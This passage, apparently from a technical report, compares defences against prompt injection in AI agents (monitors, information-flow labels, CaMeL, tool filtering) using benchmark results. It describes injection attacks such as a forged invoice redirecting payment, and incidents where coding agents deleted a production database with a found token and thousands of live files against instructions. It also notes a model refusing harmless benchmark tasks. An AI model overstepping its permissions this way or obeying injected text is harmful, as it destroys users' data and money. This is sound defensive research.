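The monitor does better on these two outcomes only because its contract is so specific and it checks every call. SARA, which is designed to stop attacks, lets calls run without a full review until it finds text that prompts a tool call. An invented account number could therefore get through in a run where the assistant had read no such text. An invoice that asks for payment would probably trigger the review. StateMirror checks facts before execution whether or not there has been an attack.

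Both columns rely on the supplier records. If Alder were a new supplier, the only account number would be the one on the invoice, and the firm would have to accept it or confirm it another way, such as by calling a number it already trusts. The first column also relies on its contract. If a model drafts the contract from the request and wrongly includes the cancellation, the monitor will allow the cancellation.

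### Following data with labels

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which labels data and uses the labels to restrict what may be done with it. Harnesses can also apply this control to an ordinary agent that chooses its steps as it goes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, Microsoft's FIDES. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people who may read it.

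When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. It is trusted only if both inputs were, and only people on both lists may read it:

```
supplier records:    trusted,    readers {bookkeeper, director}
Alder's invoice:     untrusted,  readers {bookkeeper, director, Alder}
text based on both:  untrusted,  readers {bookkeeper, director}
```

Before a tool call, the harness checks the labels against the policy. A typical policy allows a payment only if the data behind it is trusted, and an email only if every recipient is on the list of readers. Under this policy, the assistant could not make a payment based on the combined text or email it to Alder.

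In an ordinary program, software can track each value separately, so adding two numbers doesn't affect the label of a third. A language model processes its whole context together, so any part of the context may influence any part of the output. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes explicit influence, where pieces of the input reappear in the output, from implicit influence, where the input affects a decision without reappearing. If a stranger's email persuades the model to pay a supplier twice, the second payment may contain no words from the email, so a search for copied text would miss the influence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that the only safe assumption at present is that a model's output carries the labels of everything the model has read.

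Under that assumption, restrictions accumulate quickly. Once the assistant has opened one stranger's email, everything it generates is untrusted, including a payment with the right account number copied from the supplier records. Once it has opened the payroll, it can't even email Alder a thank-you note. Each new document can add restrictions but not remove them, so in a long task the agent may become unable to do anything important. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion.

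FIDES delays the point at which the planner's context gets a stricter label. When a tool returns data that would tighten the label, the harness stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner still sees data that wouldn't change the label, which makes its job easier than under the original two-model pattern. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) credits both FIDES and CaMeL with keeping the planner's context clean in this way.

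Whether the planner can work without opening its variables depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls works whatever the data is. Paying Alder a stated amount from the supplier records is data-independent, so the planner never has to open the variables. Completing the items due today on a to-do list is not, because the items determine which tools the agent needs. The planner then has to open the variable and accept the stricter label, or have a reader extract a limited answer, such as a date or a yes or no. FIDES records the answer's type, and a developer who judges that a yes or no leaves too little room for an injected instruction can treat it as trusted. But a yes can be enough for an attack, as it was in the support desk example.

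Endorsement means treating chosen untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose, and declassification means releasing chosen secrets. Nearly every useful agent needs these exceptions. If the bookkeeper checks Alder's invoice and endorses its total, for example, the assistant can pay that total. Somebody still has to decide who may make exceptions and on what evidence, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes as a longstanding difficulty. The paper also suggests research into narrower labels, for example by removing one input at a time and measuring how much the model's actions change.

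Labels have to follow decisions as well as values. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that fetches a web page a secret number of times. It never sends the number anywhere, but the website's owner can learn it by counting the visits. *SPA* (2026) therefore gives every step inside a branch or loop the label of the data that controlled it. The Alder program pays only if the total on the invoice is £1,840. Because that total is untrusted, the payment inside the branch becomes untrusted too, and a strict policy would refuse it even though the account number and the amount are both trusted. The developer would have to endorse the total or drop a comparison that protects the firm.

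### What each design trusts, blocks and needs

Real systems often combine these designs. ACE, for instance, uses a fixed plan, sandboxes and labels. The table covers each design separately, on the assumption that the harness enforces it correctly.

| Design | What it trusts | What it blocks | What people must specify in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing tools and sandboxing | The harness and the operating system | Every use of the tools, files and addresses it withholds | Which tools the task needs, and when to withdraw them |
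| Monitor that checks each call | The user's request, the contract, and any model that helps to judge calls | Operations, recipients and values outside the contract | What the request permits, and where to find true facts |
| Separation of duties | The gate, the executor and the independence of the approver | Actions that lack approval, changed after it or reuse an old one | The rules for approval, and who may approve |
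| Plan fixed before reading | The user's request and the planner | Steps outside the plan, and data flows that break the apps' clearances | Every branch the task may need, and a clearance for each app |
| CaMeL | The user's request, the planner and the interpreter | Steps outside the program, and arguments from sources that a policy rejects | The format of each tool's output, and a policy for each tool |
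| Information-flow control | The labels and the code that combines them | Calls that depend on data too untrusted or too secret for them | A label for each source, a policy for each tool, and the permitted exceptions |

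## How far does separation reduce successful injections, and at what cost?

If the bookkeeper's assistant runs on CaMeL, a stranger's email shouldn't be able to add a payment to the program or change the account it uses. Researchers have tested several such designs with real models, counting the attacks that still succeed and the legitimate tasks the agent can no longer finish.

### How the tests count attacks and tasks

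Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, a travel service, a Slack workspace and an office with email, a calendar and files. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and 35 attacker goals, such as getting money sent to the attacker's account. It pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which makes 949 cases. In each case, it plants an injection in something the agent will read, runs the agent, and checks what the agent's tool calls changed.

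The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, measured without an attack unless stated otherwise. The two measures are separate because an agent can do both, for example by paying the user's bill and also sending money to the attacker.

A low attack success rate means little on its own, because an agent that does nothing scores 0%. A weak model can also score well because it can't complete the attacker's task. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite succeeded only 2.1% of the time, but the model completed only 27.8% of its legitimate tasks.

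### Ten defences against fixed and adaptive attacks

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested ten defences with five models on 389 AgentDojo cases, leaving out the office tasks because agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. Each defence faced AgentDojo's fixed standard injection and an adaptive attack, in which a language model had six rounds to improve each injection. The attacking model was told how many attempts had succeeded but not which defence was in use.

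The table gives the results for nine of the defences, averaged over the five models. The last three restrict what the agent can do, while the others are meant to stop the model from reading or obeying the injection.

| Defence | What it does | Utility | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.4% | 27.8% | 22.8% |
| Reminder | Warns the model before each tool result | 74.0% | 18.0% | 15.8% |
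| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 68.1% | 24.6% | 20.7% |
| PromptGuard | Deletes sentences that a classifier flags | 73.7% | 24.2% | 20.4% |
| DataFilter | Uses a trained model to remove injected instructions | 71.2% | 6.0% | 16.1% |
| ProtectAI | Deletes sentences that a classifier flags | 46.3% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| PIGuard | Deletes sentences that a classifier flags | 43.5% | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| Progent | Has a model write rules for tool calls, which code enforces | 67.4% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
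| DRIFT | Has a model plan the calls and judge departures from the plan | 54.4% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the program in advance and checks where arguments came from | 37.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Some adaptive figures are lower than the fixed ones because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written injections. A real attacker could still use the standard injection, so the higher of the two figures is the better guide.

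PIGuard shows that a fixed test can be misleading. It stopped every standard injection, but with GPT-4o-mini the adaptive attack succeeded 28.0% of the time. In one successful attack, similar to the forged Alder invoice, the bill gave a false account number and a notice about where to pay, but no sentence in it read like a command. CaMeL checks where the account number came from, so it doesn't have to recognise such text, and its results barely changed under the adaptive attack.

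Vague requests made most defences weaker. When the user left the whole action to something the agent would read, such as a to-do list on a web page, adaptive attacks beat PIGuard 54.2% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. Ma and colleagues report that Progent and DRIFT don't follow this pattern, with attacks succeeding at most 11% of the time for every type of request across the three models in their main analysis. In their full results, though, attacks on the vaguest requests beat Progent with DeepSeek-v4-Flash in five of only 24 cases (20.8%).

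The averages also hide large differences between models. Each cell in the next table gives the result without CaMeL and then with it.

| Model | Utility | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% → 26.3% | 58.6% → 0.0% | 52.4% → 0.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% → 28.1% | 50.4% → 0.3% | 34.7% → 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% → 38.6% | 22.6% → 0.8% | 16.5% → 0.5% |
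| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% → 52.6% | 6.9% → 1.8% | 8.7% → 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% → 40.4% | 0.3% → 0.3% | 1.8% → 0.5% |

All the attacks that got past CaMeL were in the travel tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, the standard injection succeeded in seven of the 140 travel cases under CaMeL and in two with no defence. The numbers are small and each test ran only once, but CaMeL evidently didn't help in those tasks.

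Every model loses a lot of utility, probably in part because many of these tasks depend on untrusted data. In 11 of the 16 banking tasks, the user names the action but leaves the agent to find a detail, such as the amount or the recipient, in a file or message. A policy that treats those sources as untrusted blocks the attacker's account number but may also block the real one.

ROPE, the tenth defence, reduces task completion less. It tracks the origin of each sensitive argument and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content. GPT-4o-mini still completed 59.6% of its tasks with ROPE, and adaptive attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time. Four of the six people who wrote *AutoDojo* also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

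Six rounds of blind improvement are a modest effort. The attackers who broke twelve published defences in 2025 had far greater resources, but none of those defences limited the agent's permissions. Rewording an injection shouldn't help against a program written before the agent reads the injection, so CaMeL may well survive a stronger attack. A determined attacker would probably look for mistakes in CaMeL's policies instead.

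### Forty new cases

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that CaMeL is less suited to stopping. The group had a model rewrite AgentDojo's 40 office tasks, each paired with one attack, so that the injection stayed on the topic of the user's task, took effect only under a stated condition, and tried to change the content of an action instead of adding another one. For example, an attacker who wants the assistant to send Alder a false message doesn't need it to make an extra tool call.

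The tests used GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent and inexpensive OpenAI model. With no defence, it resisted all 40 original attacks and completed every user task while under attack. The new versions of the attacks succeeded in seven cases. The table gives the results for these new versions, with utility measured during the attacks.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 40 | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
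| None | 7 (17.5%) | |
| CaMeL | 1 (2.5%) | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor | 3 (7.5%) | 90% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 3 (7.5%) | 40% |
| MELON | 8 (20%) | |

PromptArmor uses a language model to find and delete injected instructions, and doesn't restrict the agent's permissions. At first sight, it offers most of CaMeL's protection and keeps more than three times as much utility as CaMeL does.

Forty cases are too few to show whether CaMeL is more secure than PromptArmor. CaMeL's one successful injection in 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 13%, and PromptArmor's three with a rate from about 3% to 20%. The two defences could be equally secure, or PromptArmor could be many times worse. Even the difference between seven successes and one is borderline evidence that CaMeL helped. The difference in utility, 11 tasks against 36, is much too large to be chance.

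Nobody adapted these attacks to PromptArmor either. Other filters, such as PIGuard, have done much worse against attackers who adapt, so 7.5% probably understates how often a determined attacker would succeed. For an agent that can do little harm, a filter that keeps 90% of the utility might still be the better choice.

### Hiding tools from the model

A much simpler form of separation, in which software outside the model filters the tools, seems to have prevented every unauthorised tool call. Lee and Lee cite an experiment in which models made such calls in 48.5% to 68.5% of cases when the rules were only in the prompt, in 4% to 37% when the prompt listed the permitted tools, and in none when the software filtered them.

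Lee and Lee mislabel the first range. In the original study, *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026), it applies to models that had received no rules. The study's abstract says these models had been told not to use the tools, which may explain the mistake, but the results don't support that description. The fair comparison is between a list in the prompt and a filter outside the model, and in that comparison prompt rules did considerably better than Lee and Lee's account implies.

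Uppala wrote 200 tasks that tempted an agent to use a tool from another department. In one, somebody claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to issue a refund. The agent could see between 71 and 182 tools at once. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt cut the rate of unauthorised calls from 66.0% to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 68.5% to 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 48.5% to 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

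The filter's result of zero unauthorised calls follows from its design. A call is unauthorised if it goes to a tool outside the permitted category, and the filter removes exactly those tools. If a model names one anyway, a second check refuses the call. Only a software fault could have produced another result, so the zero does not measure how a model would misuse the tools it still has.

The test also forced every model to call a tool, even when the right response was to call none. Uppala later made tool calls optional and gave the models 100 other requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With only the list in the prompt, Haiku made no call for 99% of these requests. The smaller models did so less often, but adding the filter raised the share from 35% to 86% for Qwen and from 13% to 29% for Llama.

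The filter added a median delay of 1.5 milliseconds and never refused an authorised call. On 140 legitimate requests, Llama and Haiku did about as well with the filter as with the list in the prompt, or slightly better. Qwen's success rate fell from 60.7% to 48.6%, which Uppala attributes to the different set of tools shown to it.

Hiding tools doesn't help when the permitted tool itself returns a secret. In Lee and Lee's own tests, protected data leaked in 54 of 219 adversarial trials with hidden tools and in 56 of 219 with prompt rules. In another experiment, software removed protected fields from a tool's result before the model received it. The fields reached the model in all 105 cases under prompt rules and in none with the software. But when protected values appeared outside the named fields, they were exposed in all seven test cases.

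### Tasks that need a change of plan

AgentDojo favors designs that plan everything in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six tasks among AgentDojo's 97 that require an agent to change its plan as it goes. Its own benchmark has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases in shopping, work on GitHub and everyday errands. Every task requires a change of plan and includes a helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to follow, such as a website's request to log in first.

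CaMeL allowed no successful attacks on AgentDyn, but it also completed no tasks with any of the 12 models it ran on, so the result doesn't show that it can block attacks while an agent does useful work. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the 12, completed 71.7% of the tasks.

Li and colleagues blame CaMeL's fixed program. This is plausible, although CaMeL programs can contain branches, and a good planner might foresee at least a few of the changes. Every model scored zero, which suggests that CaMeL was incompatible with these tasks from the start but doesn't show how quickly performance falls as tasks become less predictable. The agents were also told to finish without asking the user for confirmation, a remedy that a real firm would have.

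Designs that can adjust their rules did better but still reduced utility. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, utility fell from 51.7% with no defence to 36.7% with DRIFT and 25.0% with Progent. Li and colleagues found that Progent struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools, and that its errors built up until it had blocked almost everything useful. Filters had trouble with helpful instructions. ProtectAI's classifier reduced utility to 1.7% or less for all the models, apparently because it couldn't tell a website's legitimate request from an attack.

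Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, completed 55.0% of the tasks, and 9.0% of attacks on it succeeded. Li and colleagues therefore consider training the more practical approach. But the attack was AgentDojo's standard one, and Meta-SecAlign has failed badly against attackers who adapt.

Ma and colleagues later ran ROPE on the same benchmark with two models. With GPT-4o-mini, utility fell only from 46.7% to 43.3%, while the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 59.1% to 2.9%. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, utility fell from 36.7% to 25.0% and attack success from 50.5% to 0.7%. So separation can work on tasks that change. CaMeL's failure probably comes more from fixing the whole program in advance than from checking where arguments come from.

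### Whether better models lower the cost

Stronger models might lose less utility under CaMeL, because writing a whole program before seeing any data is hard. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this with five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks from AssetOpsBench, using systems in which one agent gives work to several others.

Running each agent under CaMeL lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL, which also separates instructions from data when one agent passes work to another, lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two models.

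This is encouraging, but two models don't establish a trend. Without a defence, DeepSeek-v4-Flash had the highest utility of the five models in Ma and colleagues' tests, but it also lost the most under CaMeL, 50.9 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without any security policies, which an assistant that makes payments would need. Their figures therefore show how much a fixed program reduces performance, but not the further effect of refusing calls whose arguments came from a source the policies don't allow.

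The fixed program was still enough to stop nearly every attack in their tests. They adapted AgentDojo's 949 cases to groups of agents and measured these attack success rates:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL for each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
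| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded under ordinary CaMeL succeeded because one agent had copied untrusted text into its instructions to another. For each model, no successes in 949 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, and this limit applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark.

### How often the agent has to ask

When a harness can't establish that a call is safe, it can ask the user instead of refusing, which takes some of the user's time but avoids failing the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a paper by researchers mostly at Microsoft, argues that earlier work overlooked this option and so unfairly compared a separated agent that never asks for approval with an undefended agent that may do anything. In practice, many products require approval for every action with consequences, so an agent without separation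 also interrupts the user.

The paper therefore counts approvals. It compares an ordinary agent that must ask before every consequential call with three agents that use data labels and ask only when a call breaks the policy. One is FIDES, which hides untrusted data from the planner. Another, PRUDENTIA, is built on FIDES and also tells the planner what the policies are, so that it can look for a way to do the task without breaking them. These are the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs:

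| Agent | Approvals over all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic data labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

With unlimited approvals, the agents completed similar shares of the tasks. In this comparison, separation more than doubles what the agent can do alone. With the newer o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, though PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

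PRUDENTIA asks the user for approval less often partly because it can ask them to endorse a whole email instead of each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, PRUDENTIA can ask for one endorsement and then carry out all ten. But the user has to notice any injection in the email at that point, because every later call will treat its contents as trusted. Carelessly endorsing an email could therefore do more damage than carelessly approving a single payment.

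The researchers assumed that people always approve the right calls and stop the wrong ones. They counted approvals in runs without attacks and didn't test whether real users would spot a bad request. Reviewing fewer requests should make careless approval less common, but these results can't show by how much.

On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and no attack diverted it. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the website. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model, because its planner never received the text that disrupted the ordinary agent. However, WASP has only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post. The agent can do both without reading anything an attacker wrote, so this is close to the best case for separation.

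Someone also has to review the policies. Lee and Lee simulated a central team that approves changes to the rules under which organisations share data, and estimated that it would need one reviewer for every 20 to 138 organisations. A small firm wouldn't need a team, but the bookkeeper would still have to decide who may change the supplier records and the payment rules.

### What the tests leave out

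Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine properties, such as whether the injection is visible to the user and whether it tries to change the agent's memory. Each property has two possible values, so there are 144 possible pairs of values from different properties. None of the benchmarks tested 19 of these pairs. Most of the untested pairs involved rarer kinds of attack, including those that are split across several documents, wait for a condition, or alter the agent's memory. Building these usually requires a new test environment, whereas attacks in code or another language are easy to make from existing attacks.

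Another important gap is setting up software from a repository. A coding agent doing this has to read the project's documentation and run the installation and build commands it finds there. An outsider may have written those commands, but running them is the agent's task. AgentDyn's GitHub tasks come closest because they contain instructions the agent must follow, but AgentDyn's tools are for services such as email, banking and files, and don't include a command line. WASP's GitLab tasks only involve commenting and upvoting. None of these tests measures how many malicious commands a coding agent with separated permissions would run, or how many necessary ones it would refuse.

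The choice of test cases only partly explains the difficulty. A strict policy on data labels would refuse every command in the documentation, while a contract that permits whatever the documentation requires would also permit commands an attacker put there. People could approve each command, but they would need to know which ones the project needs.

Models may also recognise the benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, and Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the environment with attacks. If so, its utility and attack success rate could be lower in the test than in ordinary use.

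### Strong models and old attacks

The standard attacks rarely succeed against several recent models, even without separation. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 multi-agent cases, and GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40 original office cases. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4% against GPT-5-mini. Li and colleagues suspect that the developers of newer models trained them on AgentDojo's widely used injection. Better general resistance could also explain the results, but GPT-5.6-Luna failed seven of the rewritten cases, so a perfect score on the original ones can be misleading.

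The benefit of separation appears to depend on these baselines. In Ma and colleagues' adaptive tests, CaMeL reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 204 to none, but the model completed 23 fewer of its 57 tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, successful attacks fell from seven to two, and the model completed 17 fewer tasks. The tradeoff for Haiku looks poor unless a single successful attack would do serious harm, as it could with an agent that makes payments.

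For strong models, these benchmarks measure the drawbacks of separation much better than its benefits. A better attacker may fool the model, but a correct rule still blocks a redirected payment however the email is worded. The main reason to separate permissions around a strong model is to limit attacks that nobody has tried yet, which the benchmarks can't measure.

How much usefulness an agent loses to separation depends heavily on how predictable its work is. The bookkeeper's firm could probably enforce a strict rule for payments like Alder's and lose little. If it also wants the assistant to handle whatever arrives in the inbox, a fixed plan would fail on much of that work. The firm would then need a design that can change its steps, and would have to accept more requests for approval.

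## How far does separation prevent damage when there is no attacker?

Attack benchmarks don't cover cases where the bookkeeper's assistant cancels the rent or makes up an account number on its own. Researchers have measured how often agents propose commands that can't work, and have built a check that catches most of them before they run. The evidence on commands that work and cause damage comes mostly from people who have lost data.

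### Commands that can't work

Shan and colleagues, who developed StateMirror, studied coding agents that were trying to fix reported bugs in Python projects. They used software to find calls that ended in an error, and people judged whether each call failed because it relied on something false. They confirmed 9,595 hallucinated calls among 120,801, or about 8%. In 43.3% of these, the agent was wrong about a file, a folder or the folder it was working in. In another 41.9%, it tried to use a Python package or function that wasn't there.

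Hallucinated calls occurred in 46.6% of the runs that failed to fix the bug and 32.3% of those that succeeded. This doesn't show that the hallucinated calls caused the failures, because failed runs averaged 30 calls and successful runs 16, which gave the failed runs more chances to include one. Per call, the rates were closer, at 8.2% and 6.2%.

Agents usually recovered, but recovery took a median of three more steps and 22,400 tokens. In 30.3% of the traced cases, the agent never retried the command, continued for a median of 18 more steps and failed the task.

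The surveyed runs are old, from a collection that the cloud company Nebius released in 2024. According to Nebius' *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*, the later runs mostly used versions of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B that the company had trained further on earlier runs. Shan and colleagues also ran Qwen3.8, a much newer open model, and their automatic check found hallucinated calls worth blocking in 79 of 475 runs (16.6%). In the survey, people found such calls in 43.9% of runs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the check misses some calls and the tasks may have differed. Still, the figure of 8% of calls is probably too high for current models.

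### Checking what a command assumes

StateMirror runs in the harness and checks the conditions a proposed call needs to succeed. For example, if an agent working in /repo proposes to run reproduce.py and the script isn't in that folder, StateMirror returns a warning that names the missing file. If the call runs Python code, StateMirror also checks that the packages and functions the code imports exist. It doesn't use a language model, and half of its checks take 1.5 milliseconds or less. When it can't tell whether a condition is met, it lets the call through.

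Shan and colleagues tested it on 2,508 calls that people had labelled by hand:

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated call | 1,011 | 390 |
| Other call | 64 | 1,043 |

Precision is the share of warnings that are correct. Recall is the share of hallucinated calls that get a warning. F1 combines the two, and is high only when both are high:

```
precision = 1,011 / (1,011 + 64)  = 0.940
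recall    = 1,011 / (1,011 + 390) = 0.722
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.817
```

The F1 score is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of the calls in the test were hallucinated and a program that warned about every call would have scored 0.717. The best of the three language models tested as judges scored only 0.604 and typically took about 18 seconds per call. These judges worked from a summary of the project, so a judge that could open the files might do better.

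Precision also depends on how common hallucinated calls are. In the test, StateMirror wrongly warned about 5.8% of the calls that were not hallucinated, but these were unusually hard to judge because the group had selected them for signs of failure. At that rate, about half of its warnings would be false in ordinary use, where perhaps 8% of calls are hallucinated. In live use, though, StateMirror gave 50 warnings in 3,829 calls, and 46 of the calls it warned about failed when the harness ran them.

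To measure how much time and how many tokens blocking saves, Shan and colleagues took the 79 Qwen3.8 runs with a hallucinated call, replayed each one up to that call, and then let the agent continue with StateMirror blocking such calls. Average time fell by 15.8%, from 739 to 623 seconds, and token use fell by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks with or without blocking. This is plausible because, without blocking, the agent would have learned much the same thing a little later from an ordinary error message. Only these 79 of the 475 runs were affected, so the time saved across all runs would be less than 3% if the affected runs were of typical length.

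### Why the damaging commands are usually valid

None of these tests measured damage. The survey could detect only calls that ended in an error, and an error usually means that little or nothing happened. Trying to delete a file that doesn't exist, for example, normally deletes nothing, and about half of the hallucinated calls were editor commands that the harness itself had rejected. Some failed calls can still do damage. A script may change several files before it reaches the missing one, or a command to switch folders may fail while the deletion after it goes ahead in the wrong folder. The survey could not detect a call that deleted the wrong file successfully, because that produces no error.

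Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) describes a case of this kind, based on a Reddit post. A user asked OpenAI's Codex for a script to remove the cache folders that Python creates. A mistake with quotation marks reduced the path in the script to a single backslash, which in Windows means the top of the current drive. The script deleted everything on that drive, including the user's projects. The top of the drive exists, so a check like StateMirror's would probably have allowed the command.

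The bookkeeper's assistant could make either kind of mistake. If the model tries to cancel a standing order with an invented reference number, the bank returns an error, but if it gives the reference number for the rent by mistake, the bank cancels the rent payments.

A warning about a missing item may lead an agent to a real but wrong one. When Shan and colleagues gave agents 100 warnings, 95 of the replacement calls no longer had the fault described in the warning, but that doesn't mean they did what the task required. Deleting the wrong file may do much more harm than opening it, which only wastes a little time. Preventing a wrong deletion takes a rule about what the agent may delete, and two incidents from 2026 show how such rules can be missing.

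### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. The two main accounts are *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted the database.

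Both accounts agree on the main events. The agent found a token, a string that works like a password for programs, in a file on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the PocketOS account. The agent used it to send Railway's API (its interface for other programs) one request to delete the volume (storage area) that held the database. Railway's system carried it out immediately, without asking for confirmation. These events are well established because Crane and Abdelwahab published the same request despite their opposing interests.

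Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the tokens and the backups. Crane wrote that Railway offered no tokens with limited permissions. Abdelwahab says it did, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also wrote that the backups had disappeared with the volume, leaving only a copy that was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway keeps further copies at another site. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, so some usable copy had survived. By then, Crane had spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails.

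The rest of the account relies largely on Crane's own statements. Crane wrote that the agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, and deleted the volume to get around a problem with its login details. Crane also wrote that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

The evidence for why the agent did this is even weaker. When Crane asked, the model generated an explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It generated this afterwards from the text in its context window, so the explanation could fit the events without identifying their cause. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

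### The 48,218 files

The only source for the other incident is a Reddit post from September 2026, in which a developer wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* calls the deletion alleged and notes that the post is no longer online. Other reports add no independent evidence. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) rely on TechRadar's coverage. The most detailed report, Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026), points out that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

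According to the developer, the agent had completed ten of eleven repairs to a program for analysing stock options. The last job was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing changes without touching the live files. The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

The old copy contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. The agent's script followed the junctions and deleted files there. Of the 55,550 deletions in the script's log, the developer attributes 7,332 to the old copy and 48,218 to the live project.

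The script also damaged the project's history, which Git kept in a folder inside the project. InternetUA reports that Git's list of file names survived but the stored contents did not. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The script had finished by the time the agent reported the mistake.

The explanation is plausible because a person who forgot about the junctions could easily write the same script. Every file the script deleted existed, and the harness may have received only one tool call, to run the script.

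### What would have stopped them

| Control | PocketOS | The 48,218 files |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Yes, if the token couldn't delete production volumes | Yes, if the agent could only read the live files |
| Sandbox | Yes, if it hid the token or blocked access to Railway | Yes, if it protected the live files and checked where each junction led |
| Confirmation by a person | Probably, if the request identified the production database | Doubtful, unless it showed which files the script would delete |
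| Separate backups | No, but they allowed Railway to restore the data | No, but they would have limited the loss |
| Delayed deletion | No, but it would have allowed an undo | No, but it would have allowed an undo |

A token limited to one project or environment might not have protected PocketOS. Railway offers such tokens, and one limited to staging couldn't have deleted the production volume. But Crane had created this token to manage the web addresses of the company's services, which probably included production services. Abdelwahab doesn't describe any ordinary token that can change web addresses but can't delete volumes. Limiting where a token works doesn't help much if it can do everything there, so least privilege also requires limiting what it can do.

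The right permissions were easier to identify in the case of the deleted files. InternetUA reports that the developer had told the agent not to change the live project. That instruction was only text in the context window, but the operating system could have enforced it if the developer had run the agent under an account that could read the live files but not change or delete them. Claude Code also has a sandbox, though Antipov notes that on Windows it requires WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. A sandbox has to resolve a junction to its target before applying its rules, or it will treat a live file reached through the junction as part of the mirror.

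Crane wants Railway to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Typing the volume's name, one of Crane's suggestions, wouldn't be enough, because a model can generate the name. A text message to someone's phone would work as long as the agent can't read its messages. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* describes database software that refuses the most destructive commands from agents until a person consents. This works only if the software detects that the command comes from an agent. Railway's API handled the PocketOS request like one from any other program.

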